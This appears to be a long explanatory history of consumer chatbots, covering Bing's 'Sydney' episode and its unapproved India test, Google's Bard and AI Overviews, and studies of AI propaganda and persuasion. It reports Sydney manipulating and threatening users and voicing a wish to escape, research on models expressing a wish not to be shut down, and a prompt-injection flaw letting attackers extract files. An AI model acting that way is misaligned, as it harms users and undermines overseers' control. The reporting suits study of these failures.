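Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, talked to Bing for two hours on the evening of February 14. He asked about its rules and then about its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of their personality that people hide. Bing wrote that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape from the search engine and that it was in love with Roose. It insisted that he was "not happily married" and returned to the subject when he tried to change it. The *Times* put the story on its front page.

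Microsoft published its post about the first week between the conversation and the article. It said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or, if provoked, give answers outside "our designed tone". It added that this took a lot of prompting and that most people would never see it. It also thanked its more persistent testers, a few of whom had kept a session going for two hours.

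On February 17 Microsoft limited Bing Chat to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and its answer. Four days later it raised the limits to 6 and 60. Bing also stopped discussing itself. When asked about its feelings or about Sydney, it replied that it preferred not to continue the conversation.

Gupta's complaint went unnoticed until February 20, when Ben Schmidt of the mapping company Nomic pointed it out on the social network Mastodon. The AI researcher Gary Marcus wrote that he at first thought it was a hoax, because it would mean Microsoft could have known about the problem in November. Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of Bing, had just said that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

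### Tay

Microsoft had a similar problem in March 2016 with Tay, a chatbot on Twitter. Tay picked up phrases from the people who wrote to it, some of whom taught it abuse, and it was soon using racial slurs and calling feminism a "cancer". Microsoft took it offline in less than 24 hours. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, later called Tay a catalyzing event for the company, which then set out to avoid repeating such mistakes.

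Tay's users supplied many of its offensive words, and what it learned from one group could affect what it wrote to everyone. Bing's model, by contrast, did not learn from its conversations, so Roose's two-hour exchange had no direct effect on the next user's session. But Bing produced hostile text that users had not supplied, sometimes after an ordinary question. A filter for slurs, the obvious response to Tay's failure, would not have caught "You are irrelevant and doomed", which contains no offensive word.

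Microsoft shut Tay down but kept Bing Chat running, with restrictions. In 2016, a chatbot on Twitter was an experiment the company could easily give up. By 2023, Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and was trying to take search users from Google.

### Why did Bing become hostile?

Microsoft blamed long conversations, saying the model could lose track of which question it was answering. This is plausible because the whole conversation is part of the prompt. GPT-2 tended to repeat a phrase, and a chatbot can repeat a tone in much the same way. After three angry replies, a fourth is the most natural continuation of the text. If a conversation grows too long for the prompt, the program also has to drop part of it.

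Reports of hostile replies became much rarer after Microsoft imposed the limits, but this is weak evidence that long conversations had caused the hostility. A limit of five turns also leaves users less time to provoke the model, and Microsoft stopped Bing from talking about its feelings at about the same time. By June 2023 the company allowed 30 turns per session, twice the length it had warned about, and the old behavior did not return on the same scale, so Microsoft had presumably changed more than the length of the conversations. Some of the hostile exchanges had also been short, including von Hagen's, which took only a few questions.

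Microsoft also said that the model sometimes reflected the user's tone. Dave Willner, then OpenAI's head of trust and safety, later told The Atlantic that an early version of GPT-4 similarly tended to be "a bit of a mirror". Mirroring can explain quarrels that grew worse with every message, but not why Bing kept declaring its love to a user who was asking about other things.

The writer Gwern Branwen suggested a further cause in February 2023. He guessed that Bing ran on an early GPT-4 that Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned on example dialogues, without the RLHF that OpenAI had used for ChatGPT. A model trained only to imitate dialogue may well write like an offended person when a conversation turns into a quarrel, because such dialogues usually continue that way. RLHF would probably have made such replies rarer.

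In March 2023, Microsoft confirmed that the new Bing had been using GPT-4 for five weeks, which means since its launch (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft had therefore released a form of GPT-4 to the public about five weeks before OpenAI released its own version on March 14. OpenAI had finished the model's initial training in August 2022 and spent months on further training and tests before that release.

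The question about RLHF is less clearly settled. Branwen came to regard the hypothesis as confirmed. A *Wall Street Journal* report, summarized in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, gives it some support. The *Journal* reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of putting the unreleased model into Bing and had wanted more training first. But in December 2023 *The New Yorker* published an account, based largely on interviews at Microsoft, in which Microsoft's version of GPT-4 underwent RLHF, with hundreds of workers comparing pairs of its answers. The article does not make clear whether they did this before February or after the scandal.

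Microsoft has confirmed which model it used. It attributed the behavior to long sessions and mirroring but published no tests of either explanation. The claim that the model lacked RLHF is still an inference, though a good one. These explanations are compatible, because a powerful model with too little corrective training would be the most likely to follow a long or heated conversation wherever it led.

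### Who approved the test in India?

The complaint from India later became part of a dispute about OpenAI's management. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review powerful models before their first release. Microsoft wrote in a statement on its safety policies that the two companies had set up the board's processes in 2021 and used them for GPT-4.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, described a gap in this arrangement in a *New York Times* story in June 2024. He said that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft did not wait for the board's approval. He said the board learned of the test through reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and did nothing to stop the wider launch. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft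 spokesperson, denied this, saying that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models and that a predecessor of the board had approved GPT-4 before its first release in early 2023.

Microsoft later reversed this denial and confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. The article, from the Indian outlet Madhyamam, summarizes an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation, which also reported that Altman had not mentioned the test at an OpenAI board meeting. Board member Tasha McCauley heard about it informally afterward.

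In May 2026 Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She said that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She did not think this model had posed a huge risk, but she was concerned about the precedent, since companies would need reliable safety procedures once the technology was more powerful. TechCrunch adds that the Indian deployment was one of the red flags that led OpenAI's board to briefly dismiss Altman in November 2023.

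Campbell testified about a test that Microsoft ran, but another allegation at the trial concerned what Altman told his colleagues about GPT-4 Turbo, a later model. The Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyer contended Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely said it did not need one. The lawyer asked an expert on nonprofit organizations to assume this was true and say whether a board could accept such conduct. The expert said it could not.

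It is still uncertain which model produced the replies to Gupta. The dates fit GPT-4, which had existed for three months by then, and the replies closely resemble those of February 2023. But Microsoft had several versions of Sydney. Parakhin wrote that the first ran on a model Microsoft had helped develop and that the company had gradually moved to OpenAI's best. The older versions could have used some of the same example dialogues as the new one, giving their replies a similar style.

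A safety review might have missed the problem, because reviewers who test for dangerous advice do not necessarily argue with a chatbot about robots. But they would at least have had a reason to ask what the Indian users were reporting.

### Misaligned, or just provoked?

On February 15, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, collected examples of Bing's replies in a post titled "Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned". He thought they were worse than anything users had got out of ChatGPT with jailbreaks, and was surprised by how poor the fine-tuning seemed. He worried most that Bing might use a larger model and that such behavior might be harder to remove from larger models. He had some evidence for this, since two months earlier he, Ethan Perez and others at Anthropic had reported that larger models more often expressed a wish not to be shut down when they answered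 as an AI assistant.

Readers of the post disagreed about how well Sydney fit that study. Perez and colleagues had also found that large models tend to agree with their users, but one of Bing's most noticeable traits was that it disagreed with them. Others replied that Bing was polite enough until somebody started an argument. If Branwen was right about the training, Bing was also not evidence that RLHF fails on larger models, because nobody had properly tried it on Bing's model.

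Microsoft's executives put more of the responsibility on the users. Scott told Roose that the more someone teases a model down a strange path, the further it moves from reality. Many people outside the company agreed, arguing that Roose had asked a text predictor for a dark secret and received competent science fiction. Lemoine's leading questions to LaMDA probably had a similar effect.

This is probably a fair description of how much of Roose's transcript came about, and it gives no reason to believe that Bing was in love or wanted anything. But the user who asked when a film was showing had not provoked Bing, and Microsoft itself wrote that the model's style was one "we didn't intend". A model can be misaligned without wanting anything. If a program that can act predicts that an offended character would take revenge, and then carries out the prediction, it does the same damage as if it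 had wanted revenge.

Sydney was mostly harmless because it could do little more than search the web and write text, and the user could close the window.

Scott thought the public testing had served its purpose, and told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Yusuf Mehdi, another Microsoft executive, had made much the same point to Axios, according to NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*: "You can’t build the perfect product in a lab". But the complaint from India shows that Microsoft did not need a worldwide launch to find the problem. A small test had already found it, and the company had failed to read the result. Iterative deployment requires someone to collect user reports and have the authority to delay the next step, and neither condition seems to have held in November 2022.

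Matsakis made a related criticism at the time, arguing that companies should talk openly about the faults of chatbots that misbehaved, even if they did not have to withdraw every one. Microsoft had not initially disclosed the Indian test or what it had learned there. Meanwhile, its president, Brad Smith, had assured the public that researchers, policy experts and engineers had studied the technology's potential harms together before the launch.

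Some people who worry about more capable AI had long expected a "warning shot", a frightening but harmless failure that would persuade the world to take the danger seriously. Branwen used Sydney to argue against relying on one. He wrote that whether an event counts as a warning is a conclusion people draw, and that by definition nothing terrible has happened yet. People who were already worried saw a misaligned system that a large company had shipped despite advice to wait, while everyone else could see a funny bug that Microsoft fixed in ten days. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant came up in the same discussion as a counterexample, because it killed nobody but changed public opinion about nuclear power. Harmless failures can have large effects, but the size of the reaction may have little to do with the size of the risk.

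A month before the first of the 2023 open letters on AI, the Sydney conversations introduced many newspaper readers to the idea that a company might not be able to predict how its own AI would behave. They do not seem to have slowed Microsoft, which opened Bing Chat to nearly everyone in March.

Prompt injection received far less attention than the declarations of love, but it has proved the more lasting problem. In its post about the first week, Microsoft mentioned that testers were asking for features such as booking flights and sending email. By 2026 its products could do such things. That June, Willison (2026) described a flaw in Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft assistant that could send messages to its user's own inbox without the user's approval. An attacker could exploit those messages to obtain the user's files. In Willison's view, such leaks were still the biggest challenge in designing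 AI agents.

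## Google's move from Bard to AI answers in search

Microsoft built Bing Chat to win users from Google, which handled about nine in ten web searches worldwide. Google had a dialogue model, LaMDA, but had barely shown it to the public. Within six months of ChatGPT's launch, Google had released a chatbot, Bard, and announced a version of its search engine that wrote answers. By 2026 those answers reached more people than any chatbot.

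### The "code red"

In December 2022 the *New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. Its reporters, Grant and Metz, compared this to pulling the fire alarm. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and its parent company Alphabet, moved teams from other projects to AI products. He also called Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, into several meetings, according to ETCentric's *Google Taps Page and Brin to Take on ChatGPT for AI Search*.

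Jeff Dean had attributed Google's earlier caution to the risk to its reputation. Pichai said in October 2025 that the company's chatbot had still had too many problems for people to accept it from Google. The company also had a commercial reason to wait. It earns much of its money from advertisements beside search results, and people who already have a full answer have less reason to click on them. Android Authority pointed out that a chatbot could reduce that income.

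Language models did not become much more truthful in the winter of 2022, so Google changed course mainly because waiting had become a greater risk to its business. Its earlier caution may still have been sincere. Millions of people had learned from using ChatGPT that chatbots make mistakes, and Google could reasonably expect them to be more forgiving than a year earlier, though investors were less so.

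### Bard and the telescope

Pichai announced a chatbot called Bard on February 6, 2023, the day before Microsoft presented the new Bing. *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* (Bove, 2023) reports that he had promised investors a week earlier that Google would release its latest AI "very soon". In *An important next step on our AI journey* (2023), Pichai wrote that selected testers would try Bard first and the public would get it within weeks. Bard ran on a small version of LaMDA that needed much less computing power than the full model.

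Google's announcement included Bard's answer to a question about which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope to share with a nine-year-old. Bard wrote that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but a European telescope in Chile had done so in 2004, 17 years before Webb's launch. Reuters reported the error on February 8. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 8% that day, reducing the company's market value by about $100 billion.

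The error was probably not the only cause. Microsoft had just shown investors a rival product, and many viewers found Google's presentation in Paris that day disappointing. Microsoft's demonstration also contained errors, but nobody noticed them for several days. Still, Google had advertised a tool for answering factual questions with a claim it had not checked, which suggests it was in a great hurry.

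Google opened Bard to the public in March. In April Pichai told the *Wall Street Journal* that people would "absolutely" be able to ask a language model questions in Google's search engine, as Fortune (2023) reported.

### From an experiment to the top of the page

Google presented an experimental version of its search engine with AI-generated answers on May 10, 2023, at its annual developer conference (Liedtke, 2023). Users had to sign up to try it. In May 2024, Google renamed the answers AI Overviews and began showing them to users in the United States who had not signed up.

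Within days, users were sharing screenshots of bad advice. One user whose cheese kept sliding off the pizza got an overview that suggested mixing about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce, an idea from a joke posted on Reddit 11 years earlier. Another overview recommended eating at least one small rock a day, which came from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, replied that some of the screenshots were fake and that the real errors mostly involved unusual questions on which the web had little serious material. Google made more than a dozen changes, including limits on satire and forum advice.

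In 2025, Google added AI Mode, a chatbot inside the search engine that users choose when they want a longer answer or want to ask a follow-up question. Both features now run on Gemini, the family of models that succeeded LaMDA. Google also renamed Bard "Gemini". The user numbers below come from Google, as reported by PC Gamer in *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* and by Rijo (2026) in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*.

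| Product | How people come to use it | Monthly users in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews | Google shows them above the search results | More than 2.5 billion |
| AI Mode | The user selects it in Google Search | More than 1 billion |
| Gemini app, formerly Bard | The user opens a separate chatbot | More than 1 billion |

By December 2025, the pressure had shifted to OpenAI. Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune that Altman sent OpenAI's staff his own "code red" memo after Google released Gemini 3.

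### An answer nobody asked for

People who open ChatGPT have chosen to ask a machine, but Google shows AI Overviews to searchers who may only want a list of websites. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, point out that many readers may not realize a machine wrote the text. They found overviews on 65% of searches phrased as questions and on fewer than 10% of the others. They suspect that people who type whole questions tend to know less about the subject. If so, the people who see the most overviews are also the least able to spot an error.

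An overview also combines many sources into one answer. On an ordinary results page, the glue tip would have appeared under a Reddit user's name, next to links to recipes that did not mention glue, so a reader could have recognized the joke from its context. The overview gave the tip in the same neutral tone as real cooking advice.

Google lists the sources for its AI overviews, but few people open them. The Pew Research Center found that people clicked on a cited source in about 1% of their visits to pages with an overview. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) note in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* that a phone may not display any sources until the user taps a button.

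Google's search engine had shown direct answers in boxes called featured snippets for about a decade before it introduced AI Overviews. A snippet quotes one page, whose author is responsible for the words, whereas Google's model writes the text of an overview.

### Do the sources support the answers?

Google has said that AI Overviews "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might", because the model writes from pages the search engine has retrieved. Xu and colleagues tested this in the spring of 2026. Over 40 days, they ran 55,393 popular searches from a computer in Virginia and collected 7,583 overviews. A language model split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the text of the cited pages.

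| Result of the comparison | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| A source clearly supports the claim | 84.6% |
| A source supports it in vaguer terms | 4.4% |
| The sources conflict with each other | 1.4% |
| A source contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| No source mentions the claim | 7.0% |

The last three rows add up to 11% of claims, or between one and two unsupported claims in a typical overview of about 13. These were unevenly distributed, and 42% of the overviews contained none. Answers about health had a higher share of supported claims than average, at about 95%.

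The 11% figure is probably too high. The researchers could not read the social media posts and videos that many overviews cite. If those sources supported every claim in doubt, the figure would fall to about 5%. Pages about weather and school closures also changed before the researchers could fetch them. The automatic checking seems sound, since two human annotators agreed with 98 of the 100 verdicts they reviewed. But the researchers used trending topics, so half of the searches were about sports, and the results may not hold for everyday searches.

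Checking whether the cited pages support a claim does not establish whether the claim is true. The advice about glue would have passed this test because the overview reported the Reddit comment faithfully, so the quality of the sources also matters. Xu and colleagues rated websites with an existing credibility score from 0 to 1. The sources in overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all links on the first page of results, but they had no advantage over the top three links, which people are most likely to read. Overviews now seldom rely on forums and social media, which made up 14% of their citations but half of the first-page links. Reddit accounted for less than 1% of citations.

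Chatbots have done worse on news. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and the AI search engine Perplexity. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31%, and 20% contained major inaccuracies. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the share of any other chatbot, mostly because of poor sourcing.

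The study covered the Gemini chatbot, not AI Overviews, so the 76% figure is weak evidence about Google's search page. The questions also included an instruction to use a particular broadcaster's reporting where possible. The broadcasters had an interest in how the chatbots treated their work, but they were also well placed to notice misquotations.

Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism had run a narrower test in March 2025. Its researchers gave eight AI search tools, including Gemini, ChatGPT and Perplexity, excerpts from 200 news articles and asked them to name each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools were wrong on more than 60% of the 1,600 queries. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI. More than half of the answers from Gemini and Grok 3 contained web addresses that were broken or made up.

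The researchers chose only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the source article among its first three results. The test therefore cannot show that ordinary search is always better, but it does show that the chatbots failed at a task an older tool could do, usually without indicating any uncertainty. Google did not respond to the Tow Center's request for comment.

### What happens to the websites?

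Google's search engine depends on pages written by other people, many of whom earn money only when someone visits. Xu and colleagues found advertisements on at least half of the pages that AI overviews cited.

The best evidence on visits comes from an experiment by Agarwal and Sen (2026), *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They paid 1,065 Americans to install a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026 and randomly assigned them to groups. One group used Google as usual. For another, the extension removed every overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. More than 95% of participants in these two groups noticed no change or were unsure.

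On searches that triggered an overview, people who could see it made 0.37 clicks on ordinary results per search, compared with 0.62 for people who could not. PPC Land reports that the revised paper puts the reduction at 39.8%, up from 38% in the first draft. Overviews appeared on about 41% of searches, so other websites lost roughly one visit for every ten searches (0.41 × 0.25). Clicks on advertisements did not change, nor did participants' satisfaction or how easy they found it to get information.

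The study randomly assigned who saw the overviews, so differences in the kinds of questions people asked cannot explain the result. But it covered only desktop computers, and two weeks may be too short for people to start missing a feature.

The extension sent a third group to AI Mode for every search. People in this group clicked less on other websites and rated their satisfaction more than a point lower on a five-point scale. But many of them dropped out or bypassed the extension, and people who choose AI Mode may well like it better than people who cannot avoid it.

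Pew had found a similar pattern a year earlier in observational data. Chapekis and colleagues recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Of the 68,879 different Google searches they recorded, 18% produced an AI overview. People clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an overview and 16% of visits to pages without one.

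Overviews appear more often for questions, and people may click less after a question anyway, so Chapekis and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allowed for the wording of each search and the habits of each person. For a short search that was not a question, the odds of a click were about half as high when an overview appeared (a log-odds coefficient of about −0.68). Google dismissed the study for "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". One clear weakness is that the researchers retrieved the results pages in April, so some participants may have seen a different page in March. The later experiment avoided this problem by using an extension that recorded each page as the person saw it, and it still found a large effect.

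Individual sites report losses too. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) used English Wikipedia articles and their counterparts in other languages to estimate that the summaries reduced traffic by about 15%.

Google has answered that overviews lead people to search more, and Reid has argued that the remaining clicks are of higher quality. Agarwal and Sen found no change in how often people searched. They also measured click quality, including how long people stayed on the websites they visited and how often they went straight back to Google. According to ProMarket, none of these measures differed between the groups.

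The old worry about advertising has partly come true. In October 2026, Pichai reported that searches were growing at their fastest rate in five years (Kanchwala, *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*). But search revenue growth slowed for the second quarter in a row, and Google gave AI Mode's lower advertising income as one reason (Southern, *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth*, 2026).

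### Whose words are they?

Courts have long treated a search engine as a guide to what other people publish, which limits its liability for their false statements. This protection fits generated answers poorly. In June 2026 a Munich court ruled that AI Overviews are Google's own words and that Google is liable when they are false (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*). The overviews had falsely linked two local publishers to scams. Google said it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*).

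Two American lawsuits have continued despite Google's attempts to end them early. James Keene, whose story inspired the television series *Black Bird*, sued because overviews had described him as a murderer serving a life sentence. One overview cited a Wikipedia article that, according to his complaint, did not contain the claim. Google's model may have confused him with the convicted kidnapper he was sent to befriend in prison, since both men appear in most articles about the case. A judge let part of the lawsuit proceed in September 2026. In October Keene filed an amended complaint alleging that the false statements continued long after he told Google about them (Bot Mutiny, *Keene v. Google*, 2026). No court has yet decided whether his allegations are true.

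In the other case, Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google over false accusations of serious crimes in the output of its chatbots and models. Google said in 2025 that most of the claims involved Bard hallucinations it had worked to fix in 2023. In July 2026 it lost its bid to dismiss the case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

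Publishers object even to accurate overviews. When Xu and colleagues collected their data, a publisher could keep its text out of overviews only with settings that also affected how its pages appeared in ordinary search results. Most publishers depend too heavily on Google to risk disappearing from it. Penske Media, the owner of *Rolling Stone*, sued Google in September 2025, alleging that this arrangement forces publishers to supply material for a product that takes away their readers. The European Commission opened a formal competition investigation in December 2025, and the British competition authority has proposed that publishers should be able to refuse AI summaries. Google disputes that its summaries harm the web. Nick Fox, a Google executive, said in May 2025 that "from our point of view the web is thriving".

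## Machine-written propaganda and spam: the forecast of 2019 tested

When OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in February 2019, it listed possible misuses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts, and spam and phishing. All of these require someone who wants to deceive or harm, whereas Google's overviews can mislead people without anyone intending it. OpenAI gave no dates or amounts, so the list is hard to refute. But later evidence can test the assumption behind it, that the labor of writing limited such activity and a language model would remove the limit.

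Propaganda took labor before 2019. During the 2016 American election, Russia's Internet Research Agency used 400 people to publish almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at its height, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. That is two or three pieces per person per week, so unless the count leaves a lot out, the staff must have spent much of their time on something other than writing.

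### Tweets and articles by GPT-3

In 2019 Kreps and McCain asked whether readers found GPT-2's news stories credible. Later researchers tested whether machine-written text could mislead people or change their opinions.

In *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) showed 697 people true and false tweets, some written by Twitter users and some by GPT-3. Participants could not tell which tweets GPT-3 had written. They were slightly worse at recognizing its false tweets, scoring 0.89 out of 1, compared with 0.92 for false tweets by people. GPT-3's accurate tweets were also easier to understand than those by people, which would help a health ministry as much as a propagandist.

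Josh Goldstein and colleagues compared propaganda written by GPT-3 with real propaganda in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024). They took six articles from covert foreign campaigns and had GPT-3 write new articles that made the same points. The experiment included 8,221 Americans. Agreement with an article's main claim was 24.4% among those who had read nothing, 47.4% among those who had read the original, and 43.5% among those who had read GPT-3's version. When a person discarded GPT-3's weaker articles, the rest were about as persuasive as the originals.

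People often agree with a claim right after reading a one-sided argument for it, so the jump from 24% to over 40% is weak evidence of lasting belief. The four-point gap between the two kinds of article is more informative, because it means a propagandist could replace the writer with GPT-3 and lose very little persuasive effect.

### Why conversations persuade better

Unlike an article, a chatbot can answer a reader's objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discuss political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after. Talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, moved opinions 2.9 points (41%) further than reading a 200-word message it had written. For GPT-4.5, the advantage was 52%.

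In this study, giving a model personal information added less than half a point on average, although many people had feared that models would tailor their arguments to each person's weaknesses. Telling it to use facts and evidence worked better, raising the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. But with that instruction, 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims probably did not cause the gain in persuasion, because another model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make things up.

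Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a reward model, similar in principle to the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. They used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of an open model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as that of a much larger commercial model. Anyone can run a model of that size without a company monitoring its use, so controls on commercial chatbots cannot prevent this use.

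A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled people. The four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, who were not told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. In three, participants discussed British policy questions, typically for 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

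| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | How much further the AI moved opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's main advantage seems to have been volume. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

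The fourth experiment measured behavior. Participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to the AI or to canvassers from a firm that formerly raised money for the charity. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

### From a survey to an election

An effect of 13 points would decide almost any election if it applied to every voter. But a campaign affects only the people it reaches:

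change in average opinion = share of voters who take part × effect on each participant

If a campaign got one voter in a hundred to discuss an issue with a chatbot for 15 minutes, an effect of 12.9 points would move average opinion by 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned their participants again 5 to 10 months later, the effect had fallen to 1.9 points, which would leave a change of about 0.02 points. If a tenth of voters took part in the final week of the campaign, the change would be 1.3 points, enough to matter in a close race.

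Few campaigns could reach that many people. The researchers paid their participants, who had chosen to take part, whereas most voters ignore political messages. People may also change their minds about housing policy and still vote for the same party. Opposing campaigns can use chatbots too, and a conversation with one may replace an argument with a friend that would have had a similar effect.

Election results cannot settle the question either. Nobody could separate a shift of a tenth of a point from everything else that affects how people vote, so the lack of a visible effect does not prove there was none.

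### A propaganda site that adopted GPT-3

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied a real operation before and after it began using a language model. DC Weekly looked like an American news site but belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 20, 2023, it copied articles, mostly from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and replaced their names with its own. From then on, a model rewrote articles from Fox News and Russian state media. The operators did not always check the results. One article carried a note that GPT-3 had generated it, and others mentioned the slant the operators had asked for, such as a cynical tone about NATO.

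Wack and colleagues collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in the busier months before a summer lull. In a survey, 880 Americans read articles about the war in Ukraine from before or after the change. Both sets increased agreement with the article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could be due to chance. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

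The study also reports that the site covered a greater variety of topics. This rests partly on a measure called entropy, which rose from 0.29 to 0.45:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of an article that belongs to topic i. An article about one topic scores zero, and one spread evenly over many topics scores high. Wack and colleagues averaged the scores of individual articles, so their result shows that single articles mixed more topics. A site that covered fifty subjects in fifty single-topic articles would still score zero. Their separate finding that the site drew on a wider range of sources is better evidence of variety.

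The operators changed their sources at the same time as their method, and Wack and colleagues acknowledge that other things may have changed too. It is also unclear how much writing the model saved, because DC Weekly had previously copied its text. The model made copied articles hard to trace with a search engine and gave mainstream news the slant the operators wanted.

DC Weekly also helped spread more than a dozen invented stories. One was that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media. Wack and colleagues think the site's other articles served mainly to make it look like a real newspaper.

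### What the AI companies see

In January 2023, a report co-written by OpenAI researchers predicted that language models "will likely transform online influence operations", according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Poses Propaganda and Hacking Risks, Researchers Say* (2023). In May 2024, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* named several operations that had used its models, including the Russian campaign Doppelganger and the Chinese network Spamouflage. Defense One (2024) reported that, by OpenAI's own analysis, none of them had much impact.

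OpenAI and Anthropic rate such operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from category 1, for material that stayed on one platform without spreading, to category 6, for the highest level of impact. The cases below come from four 2026 reports: OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February) and its later *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September).

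| Operation | What the models wrote | Category | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese accounts posing as Americans | Comments about data centers and tariffs | 1 | OpenAI |
| Advertising agency in France | At least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites | 2 | Anthropic |
| Russian promotion of a fake research institute | Social media posts | Low 3 | OpenAI |
| Russian network Rybar | Posts and comments in several languages | High 3 | OpenAI |
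| Articles by an apparently invented scholar, "Dr Manuel Godsin" | Commentary that African news sites published | Low 4 | OpenAI |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Daily material for a radio station | 4 | Anthropic |

The agency in France wrote the most articles by far but reached almost nobody. The operations with the widest reach placed their text with a radio station or established news sites. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a Chinese actor that similarly succeeded in placing Spanish-language articles critical of the United States in mainstream Latin American media.

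Google reached a similar conclusion in February 2026. It reported that users of its Gemini models had become more productive, but in influence campaigns it "did not see evidence of successful automation or any breakthrough capabilities" (quoted by MEXC). By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was describing the "industrial-scale application of generative models" by attackers, though it mainly covered hacking.

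An AI company can observe only its own users. In October 2025, someone linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister soon afterwards. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same person asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user's reports mentioned hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese models running on the operators' own computers.

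Anthropic also usually cannot follow an operation once the material leaves its platform, and it chose its cases because they were notable, so they are not a representative sample. Both companies benefit from showing that they catch offenders, and OpenAI, which needs data centers, has an interest in exposing foreign criticism of data centers. Company reports also leave out operations that no company has noticed, which may include the most successful one.

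### Is writing the hard part?

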